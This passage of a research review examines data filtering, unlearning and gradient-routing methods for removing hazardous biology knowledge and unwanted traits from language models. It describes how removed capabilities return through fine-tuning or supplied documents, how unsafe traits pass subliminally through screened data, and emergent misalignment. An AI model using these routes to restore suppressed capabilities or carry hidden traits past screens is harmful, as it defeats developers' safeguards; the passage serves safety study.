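The gap between filtered and unfiltered models has so far widened as models grow, although substitution should narrow it. In the protein models, the gap widened on all three kinds of test that Maiwald and colleagues used. On one of these, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, the main filter reduced precision by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion. In the medical experiments, the computational slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering.

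*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The paper is mainly about a localisation method, but it includes filtered models for comparison. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed domains and stayed small on the retained ones.

Longer training also seems to widen the gap. For the 650-million-parameter protein model, the added error from removing viral proteins grew from 0.038 nats early in training to 0.107 at the end. Maiwald and colleagues based their design on models that trained for more than three times as long, so a full-length run might have shown a larger effect.

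Filtered models keep learning about the forget domain even as the gap widens. Their predictions for viral proteins and medical text improved with size, but more slowly than those of unfiltered models. If document filtering causes a 30-fold slowdown, the filtered model knows as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. If that smaller unfiltered model would be dangerous, so would the filtered one. For this kind of knowledge, document filtering works more like a delay than a permanent barrier, and the length of the delay depends on how fast developers increase their computation.

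### How much of this is substitution?

Most of the remaining knowledge in the text experiments can be explained without substitution. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at or near chance when they could not compare answers. In the medical experiments, document filtering left medical words in most of the corpus. Chen and colleagues' filtered model kept two-thirds of its above-chance score, but they didn't measure how many hazardous documents remained, so it is unclear whether the model learned from those or from harmless text.

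The protein experiments are stronger evidence of substitution because the labels were thorough and nearly all the viral proteins were removed. Larger models still improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and removing similar non-viral proteins made their predictions of viral sequences worse. Substitution therefore happens to some extent, and it depends on how closely the remaining data resembles what was removed.

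Roland and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained small models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving out some of the topics. On one omitted topic, stories about deadlines, the filtered model predicted text as well as the unfiltered model had 65% of the way through its training. Stories about deadlines share most of their vocabulary and structure with other children's stories, so the filtered model could learn most of what it needed from the remaining topics. Hazardous biology presumably falls somewhere between this case and retroviruses. Harmless text may contain a lot that resembles general laboratory methods but little that resembles particular facts about a pathogen.

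Even the protein result doesn't show that filtering *pushes* a model towards substitutes, because the unfiltered model trained on the same non-viral proteins and may have learned just as much about viruses from them. In the regression example, the 36% is more like the part of the prediction *X* could supply anyway than the rise in *X*'s coefficient when *Z* was missing. None of these five studies tested for such a rise.

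The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, scores 72% on the same test. Models that learn little about a subject from training on it directly are unlikely to infer it from scattered hints. The widening gap could therefore narrow at larger sizes. Rathi and Radford think this is possible and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

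Multiple-choice questions might not reveal any hazardous capability that a filtered model still has. They tend to test particular facts, which harmless text is less likely to supply than the rest of a subject. A filtered model might therefore fail the questions and still plan an experiment well, because it learned to do that from thousands of permitted papers.

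## By what other routes can a removed capability return?

The clearest route is for a user or a search tool to supply the removed documents after training. A model may also work out a missing fact from hints in the remaining text, but researchers have seen this only in small artificial tasks. In other experiments, models have picked up preferences and habits from training data about unrelated subjects, but these tested behaviour rather than technical knowledge such as virology.

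### Working out a fact from hints

Even if a developer deletes every document that states a fact, other documents may imply it. In out-of-context inference, a model infers such a fact during training and can later state it without any of those documents in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can do this.

They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a code-named city and a known one. No single statement is enough to identify a city. For example, one statement is that City 50337, which is Paris, is 16,900 km from Sydney, but so is every other point on a large circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city leaves at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third distance is usually enough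 to tell which is correct.

The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the models couldn't guess from a near neighbour. The researchers also added random noise to the distances so that the models couldn't match them to memorised figures. There were 5,045 statements about each hidden city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about typical food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

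GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and did not let it reason step by step. So the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the puzzle when asked.

The other four tasks had the same form, with results that depended heavily on the kind of fact.

| Hidden fact | What the model trained on | Result for GPT-3.5 |
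|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic function, such as *x* + 14 | Inputs and outputs | Could write out most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Single flips | Answers distinguished the two coins in 22 of 24 models |
| The values of several yes-or-no variables | Whether sums of them were odd or even | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |
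| Which two functions produced the data, with no names given | Inputs and outputs | Better than the baseline, but poor |

Models were also weak at combining inferred facts. On questions that required applying one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, which suggests the ability grows with scale. But OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ, so size may not be the only reason.

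Rebuilding a filtered subject would be much harder than any of these tasks. Every statement about Paris used the same code name, which helped the model connect them, and it performed poorly on the one task without names. In a pretraining corpus, the hints would be unlabelled and scattered among many unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 also already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to learn that City 50337 was another name for it. A model trained without virology papers may have no comparable knowledge to connect the hints to. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage this kind of inference where it would matter for safety.

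*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports mixed results for a newer model, GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned it on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put typical replies from one chatbot in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two. Seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

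Models seem to infer things about their own behaviour more easily. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to pick the risky option in a series of choices. In some circumstances, the models then described themselves as risky, although they had been trained only on the choices.

All of these models are far weaker than today's, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can infer. Also, none of the experiments removed a subject from a pretraining corpus and checked whether the model inferred it from the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provides the closest evidence. It found that filtering became more effective as model size increased, which counts against such inference, at least in small models.

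### Supplying the knowledge at the time of use

Filtering cannot remove a document that a model is given after training. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from a collection of hazardous biology documents and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts without help, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model closed-book, with only the questions, and open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

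The filtered models did badly on closed-book questions but well on the open-book version. They had learned reading comprehension from ordinary text, and that was enough to find the answer. The test is easy, because anyone with the abstract should be able to answer the questions. Combining many papers into a workable plan, or noticing that one of them is wrong, would probably depend more on background knowledge that a filtered model lacks.

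O'Brien and colleagues could block this route with circuit breaking, a form of excision that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. Treated models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But every defence they tried, alone or combined with filtering, failed when they both fine-tuned the model on hazardous documents and gave it the abstract.

A filtered model's ability to use information it reads can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of the removed knowledge, but only for trusted users.

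#### Does search make filtering pointless?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argued in 2026 that filtering was the wrong approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei reported that removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those fields, and expected this effect to shrink as models use tools to do research and rely less on what they have memorised. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers, separate models that screen for misuse and that it can update when someone finds a way around them.

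This verdict was less favorable than that of Anthropic's August 2025 study, in which Chen and colleagues reduced hazardous knowledge without a significant loss elsewhere. Wei did concede that filtering might suit other subjects, such as research on how to control AI systems, where removing the papers would affect ordinary users little.

O'Brien replied that Wei had left out most of the details needed to judge the result. Wei hadn't said how much hazardous knowledge fell compared with harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects, or whether the filter was a simple list of words or something more careful. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run these exact experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from neighbouring subjects, because adding extra general biology in O'Brien's own project had prevented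 most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

O'Brien's other objection was that if only a small number of scientists need the knowledge and the danger comes from the general public, a developer could pretrain one filtered model and make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, and registered biologists would get one trained further on the deleted documents. This would avoid much of the loss to science that worried Wei, but the developer would have to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist and keep the second model secure.

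On the narrower question of tools, Wei has the stronger case when the model is hosted. A company that can reliably stop its model from looking up and using hazardous papers can probably use the same monitoring to stop it from reciting them, so filtering adds little. For open-weight models, whose users can remove any monitor, filtering at least makes a misuser find the right documents.

How much protection filtering gives depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the hazardous documents. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the model would add little, since a person with a search tool could use that tool alone. O'Brien (2026) withdrew that argument as a product of the chatbot era. O'Brien can already write code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate experiments around the clock. O'Brien now thinks filtering alone cannot make open-weight models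 safe, and worries that the 2025 paper was too optimistic.

A commenter on O'Brien's earlier announcement of the paper described a variant in which nobody supplies any documents. The user says what a device should do without naming it, and the model works out a design from general physics and chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this would work, because they tested fairly weak models on single questions, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions or work through long problems.

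### Habits that survive the removal of their examples

Developers may also want to remove a behaviour, such as flattery or political bias. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to do this by filtering the data used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

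For each behaviour, they did the following:

1. Score all 25,000 or so training examples by how much each one seemed to contribute to the behaviour. They tried several methods, including a language model as judge and statistical estimates of influence.
2. Remove the highest-scoring 10%, or in a later round 25%, and fine-tune the model again from the same starting point.
3. Compare the result with a model trained after the removal of the same number of examples at random.

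Targeted removal mostly worked no better than random removal. About 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold type.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples most closely tied to refusal reduced it, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back. Coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours but did not make the model refuse more.

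The scoring methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a behaviour with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

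| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of the financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimated from gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0% |

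When the bad examples were distinct and the judge found nearly all of them, the behaviour disappeared. The failures on ordinary habits therefore need another explanation.

Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning. An earlier stage of its training, on 100 billion tokens, included instructions and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on almost any set of helpful answers may then bring out a whole assistant personality, including habits that don't appear in those answers. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model without that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

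If they are right, the study is weak evidence against filtering a whole corpus, because the earlier data still contained the documents from which the models learned the habits. The models were also rough imitations of the published OLMo 3. Only 49% of their answers passed a test for usable assistant replies, compared with 98% of OLMo 3's. Some of the measured "behaviours" may reflect only how consistently a model acts like a chatbot.

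### Traits carried by unrelated data

A trait can sometimes pass from one model to another through text that never displays or mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment on this effect, called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

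Ordinary prose can carry a preference without mentioning it, which leaves a topic filter nothing to remove. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased existing text, and strict checks confirmed that the meaning was kept. Student models trained on the paraphrases increased their preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that using more filtered data can make the trait easier to recover. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

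The student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 preferences for colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes affected the student's liking for another colour more than its liking for the same one. A developer who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss this.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe habits could pass between AI agents through cleaned records of their work, including in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also raises the possibility that the filter's selection of records reveals the teacher's trait, even though each record looks clean. This could happen if the trait affects which records pass the filter. The evidence for this explanation was not statistically significant, and transfer persisted in the larger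 models even when the filter kept most of the data.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student seeing the same background instructions in training and testing. In one experiment, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when the researchers left them out of the test, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found essentially none in Ministral.

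Pretraining adjusts all the weights and has no fixed background instructions, so these results give little reason to expect subliminal learning from an ordinary filtered corpus. The risk is more plausible when a developer fine-tunes a filtered model on text that an unfiltered one wrote. Even then, the evidence concerns preferences and conduct, such as a preference for cats learned from lists of numbers, which is very different from knowledge of virology.

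#### Blocking one signal after another

*A balloon effect* (2026) is the closest match to the idea that a ban pushes something into proxies. Kim and Choi instructed models to love a particular animal or feel a particular emotion, and then to write only in a restricted format, such as numbers or punctuation. They found the character that each model overused most in a given position compared with a neutral model, banned it there, and had the model write again. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait, format and model, but in none of 24 runs with neutral instructions.

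When Kim and Choi imposed a stronger ban, on all digits, a model instructed to love snails wrote "snail". When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the word's first three letters, it wrote strings such as "snill" and "snoo".

Among the first one to three replacement signals in a chain, 73% to 96% were tendencies the model already had before any ban. From the seventh stage on, 64% to 89% appeared only after the earlier bans. In those later cases, banning one signal caused another to appear. The filtering experiments on text and proteins have not tested whether filtering has the same effect.

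But the model still had the trait during the bans, because its instructions told it to love snails throughout. This is more like stopping a model that knows virology from using certain words than like training one without virology papers. The relocated signals also transferred less of the trait to the student. Under the widest ban, the outputs of a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving teacher remained 81% as different as before, but transfer to the student fell to a quarter of its earlier level. And when Kim and Choi installed a preference by fine-tuning instead of by instruction, they found no chain of replacement characters in any of 144 combinations.

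### Are facts easier to remove than dispositions?

Filtering worked fairly well on biology facts and badly on most of OLMo's habits. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested a reason for this kind of difference. In their view, filtering can remove specific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, but a disposition, such as a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge and can come from many kinds of text. They proposed this after two other teams found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes left models more vulnerable to hostile prompts, even after safety training.

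Research on emergent misalignment supports the claim about dispositions. In earlier work, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect under a wide range of training conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow bad habit alone, but that this required changing the training objective. The general disposition fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. A developer who filtered out all malicious conversation but kept the insecure code could therefore still end up with a malicious model.

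However, several counterexamples complicate a simple division between facts and dispositions. Refusal is a disposition, and Rosser and Lee could filter it out. Emergent misalignment is a very broad disposition, yet it disappeared when they removed the financial advice that caused it. Its origins in pretraining may also be traceable. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work by Vetter and colleagues that linked internal features behind emergent misalignment to pretraining documents.

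A specific fact can also be spread widely through the training data. Thousands of statements implied the identity of City 50337, so deleting any hundred of them would have made little difference.

A better predictor of whether filtering will work is how concentrated the evidence is. Filtering should work when only a few recognisable documents support a fact or habit. Validating feelings is a hard case even for this rule. The phrase was rare, and Rosser and Lee thought the model had learned the habit during fine-tuning, but they still couldn't filter it out. Perhaps the model picked it up from the general tone of many answers, which would make the evidence more widespread than the phrase.

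Hazardous biology probably includes both concentrated knowledge, such as facts about a particular pathogen, and widely spread knowledge, such as how to plan an experiment. This could explain why O'Brien and colleagues' models scored near chance on factual questions, while Wei saw only small effects from narrow filtering. The two results are compatible if Anthropic tested whole tasks that depend on general laboratory skill. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style questions or practical tasks designed by experts, but Wei's post doesn't say.

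## How can a model learn hazardous material and then have it removed?

A developer can suppress hazardous knowledge after training, or confine it to certain weights during training and then delete those weights. The developer can also label the material in the training text and hold the label fixed when the model is in use. Suppression takes the fewest resources, but most of the knowledge usually stays in the weights. Confinement has come close to matching filtering in small models, and it works better than filtering when many hazardous documents are unlabelled.

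All of these methods resemble train-then-mask, in which the developer trains a model on a sensitive variable and then holds that variable constant. But a language model has no single variable for virology that could be held constant, and the methods differ mainly in how they work around this.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

The best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise:

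‖*h*(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

Here *h* stands for the new model's activations at one chosen layer and *h*<sub>0</sub> for the frozen model's. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text, *x*<sub>f</sub>, towards a random direction, *u*, scaled up by a large constant, *c*. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text, *x*<sub>r</sub>, close to the frozen model's. The number *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

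Li, Pan and colleagues report results for CUT, a closely related method that replaces the random direction with the difference between the model's activations for pairs of prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The WMDP-Bio score of a larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its MMLU score fell by about four points.

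In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that a random target direction, as used in RMU, is neither necessary nor the best choice. Their method, circuit breaking, trains the new model so that its activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original model's. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at a right angle, with negative values counted as zero. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. Its weight starts at zero and rises to equal the first term's by the end of training.

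The treatment was meant to stop the model from giving harmful answers, whatever trick a user tries. Llama-3-8B's average rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions, nearly all of them attacks. The model's score on a conversation test hardly changed.

Both methods start as train-then-mask does, by training the model on everything, but they have no single input to hold constant afterwards. Instead, they train the network to scramble its activations when text looks hazardous, so hazardous text that the network doesn't detect may get through. Li, Pan and colleagues also found that updating only three neighbouring layers was enough, so whatever the other layers store about virology presumably stays there.

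### Does suppression remove anything?

Li, Pan and colleagues thought the treatment removed the hazardous knowledge. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers from the treated models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the knowledge. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

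Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that a probe reads activations and can miss what is in the weights. They propose a stricter standard. For example, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should look the same as they would have if the right answer had been 1949.

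Nobody can check directly whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, so researchers tested it with facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Any recovery on those 157 facts therefore means that the knowledge was still in the weights.

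For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the treated models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU, for training that directly raises the error on the unwanted facts, and for training on wrong answers. The 88% includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 60% on four-option questions, a treated model with 88% of that accuracy would score about 53%, which is still 79% of the original's margin above chance. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back the held-out years.

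They found an exception when they first taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods then kept recovery below 35%, not far above chance, but RMU did not. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse. Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so tests on invented facts probably make unlearning look better than it is.

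Other unlearning methods can fail without any retraining. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about famous people. This cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice ones. A method that lowers the probability of the original text also worked less well on multiple-choice questions. It cut the right answer's probability by 49% when the model had to fill in a blank, but by 20% when it only had to name the letter of the correct option, because unlearning had made words such as "1947" less likely but not letters such as "A".

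How hard a fact is to erase also depends on how often it appears in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach sorted facts by how often the two names in each one occur together in the training corpus of Olmo-7B, a fully open model. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) reports that the more frequent facts were harder to erase. Rare technical details about a pathogen may therefore be easier to remove than general laboratory methods. The researchers also found that different measures of success can give conflicting results for the same model, and more so as models grow.

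### Confining knowledge during training

For every training example, an algorithm calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. These calculated changes form the gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of the changes, depending on what the example is about. Their procedure for removing a capability has three steps:

1. Expand. Add spare neurons to certain layers of the network.
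2. Route. Train from scratch on the whole corpus. On hazardous tokens, reduce or block the changes to the original neurons in those layers, so that the spare ones do most of the learning.
3. Ablate. Delete the spare neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

*Beyond Data Filtering* refines this into selective gradient masking. The developer sets aside a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject and sorts the training text into three groups: text a classifier confidently labels hazardous, text it confidently labels harmless, and unlabeled text.

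| Text | While the model predicts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The whole network is active | Marked weights only |
| Labelled ordinary | Marked weights are set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the marked weights to zero. The second rule prepares the model for this by training it on ordinary text without those weights. The original method blocked signals travelling backward through the network, which disturbed the other weights' learning and still let some hazardous examples change weights they shouldn't. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* calculates every weight change normally and then discards the forbidden ones.

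This is much closer to train-then-mask than RMU is, because the marked weights play the same role as the coefficient on *Z*. In the worked example, *Y* = *X* + 2*Z*. If rows with *Z* = 1 change only the coefficient on *Z*, and the other rows set the slope on *X*, the slope settles at 1 and the coefficient at 2. Deleting the coefficient leaves *Y* = *X*, the same result that filtering gave, and that train-then-mask gave before its final constant was added. The theorem behind train-then-mask doesn't cover neural networks, so deletion isn't guaranteed to work this cleanly in a language model.

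### Absorption

A developer who has the labels needed to confine hazardous text could use them to filter it out instead. Cloud and colleagues argue for confinement because labels always miss some documents, and confinement can catch part of what they miss. They call this effect absorption. In their explanation, the labelled examples build features in the marked weights that are useful for the whole subject. When the model trains on an unlabelled hazardous document, those features are active and already help to predict it, so the remaining error is small and the rest of the network has little left to learn.

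The worked example can show how much this helps. Suppose the slope on *X* is already correct, and the model has two places to store the effect of *Z*, one marked and one ordinary. Both start at zero. Labelled rows change only the marked coefficient, while unlabelled rows change both equally. If a share *s* of the *Z* = 1 rows is unlabelled, the ordinary coefficient grows *s* times as fast as the marked one, and both stop when they add up to 2. The ordinary one therefore ends at:

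2*s* / (1 + *s*)

Deletion leaves 0.18 of the effect when 10% of the rows are unlabelled, and 0.67 when half are. Filtering does worse in both cases because the model can learn the full effect of 2 from the rows the filter missed.

Cloud and colleagues found that absorption spread well beyond the labels. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined the word "California" to one of the numbers that the layers pass along. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which nobody had labelled. A rival design, DEMix, didn't have this effect. That fits the explanation, because DEMix uses separate modules that are active only on text with their own label, and an inactive module can't reduce the error on unlabelled text.

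Absorption is also relevant to proxies. Selective gradient masking switches the marked weights off for text labelled "ordinary". If that text depends on hazardous knowledge, as a news report on an outbreak might, the other weights have to learn whatever helps to predict it, just as they would in a filtered model. When the same report is unlabelled, the marked weights are on and can supply the knowledge, so there is less pressure to learn a substitute. By this reasoning, a developer should leave borderline text unlabelled and label only clearly unrelated text "ordinary", but no published experiment has tested this.

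### Experiments with imperfect labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The model had 64 million parameters, and the marked part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. The researchers then deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled.

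Once a little Spanish slipped through, filtering deteriorated much faster than selective gradient masking. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without restriction. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

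The method made the model's English somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was about as good at English as a model trained with a 99% effective filter was after 80% of its training.

Spanish is an easy case because almost every Spanish sentence resembles the labelled Spanish and differs from English. The second, harder experiment aimed to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article one main subject, so biology inside a medical article went unlabelled.

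The model was worse at biology than a model trained with the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and even than one trained with the strict filter, which also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. Yet it predicted text on those neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered model. It had evidently learned some medicine from the medical articles but less of the biology in them. On general subjects, it was about as good as an unfiltered model trained with 5% or 6% less computation.

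The researchers also tested for absorption directly. They took a model trained on the two languages with perfect labels, ran new text through it without any restrictions, and measured how strongly each example would change each group of weights relative to their size. Spanish text would have changed the marked weights far more than English text, as the theory predicts. The evidence from the other weights is weaker, because both languages would have changed them by similar amounts, so Spanish still had some effect on them. *Beyond Data Filtering* suggests that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

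#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues tested localisation with a separate removable module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). In their main experiment, which used 800-million-parameter models, each hazardous example always changed the module for its subject and had a 50% chance of changing the shared weights too. This is less strict than selective gradient masking and a little more like train-then-mask, where all the coefficients adjust together while the sensitive variable is present.

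With full labels, the results closely matched those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on both the removed subjects and the rest. However, the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. The 5-billion-parameter model also gave an odd result on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings.

Roland and colleagues then labelled only half of the training data, again at 800 million parameters. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. The modules clearly helped, but a model 60% of the way through training has learned a great deal, so they do not replace good labels. Roland and colleagues say they have not confirmed that absorption is the reason for the advantage.

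*Beyond Data Filtering* left randomly chosen Spanish text unlabelled, but a real classifier misses documents systematically, perhaps because they use unusual vocabulary. Such documents may share too little with the labelled ones for the marked weights to absorb them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses this problem for behaviour, using monitors with systematic blind spots. It also applies gradient routing to larger models than anyone had before, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion in fine-tuning. But it adds its modules after pretraining, so it can't show whether localisation during pretraining would keep virology out of the shared weights at that size.

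### Labelling a trait and withdrawing it at use

Train-then-mask can be applied almost literally to language models. The developer writes the sensitive variable into the training text, then fixes its value in every prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues did this for toxic language in 2023. In one version, they began each toxic post in the corpus with a sentence labeling it toxic, and each harmless post with one labeling it non-toxic. They then began every prompt with "This is a non-toxic post".

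*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included this method in a comparison of small models. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, a toxicity detector gave answers from the model trained with labels an average score of 19.0 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on clean text without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, a second set, the labels hardly helped (30.1 against 31.2). The labelled model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

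Inoculation prompting applies the idea to fine-tuning. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, training is less likely to make the trait part of the model's default behaviour. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models were fine-tuned on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without it, they did not show emergent misalignment. But the trait was still there, since the instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

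Steering during training does the same thing inside the network. The developer changes the model's activations while it trains by adding a direction that represents the trait, and stops adding it when the model is in use.

These methods copy both steps of train-then-mask and share its weakness, which is that whoever writes the prompt sets the variable and can set it back. They may well be useful for a model's manners, but they would do little to restrict knowledge of virology, because a user who wants that knowledge will ask for it.

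### Does including toxic text make toxicity easier to remove?

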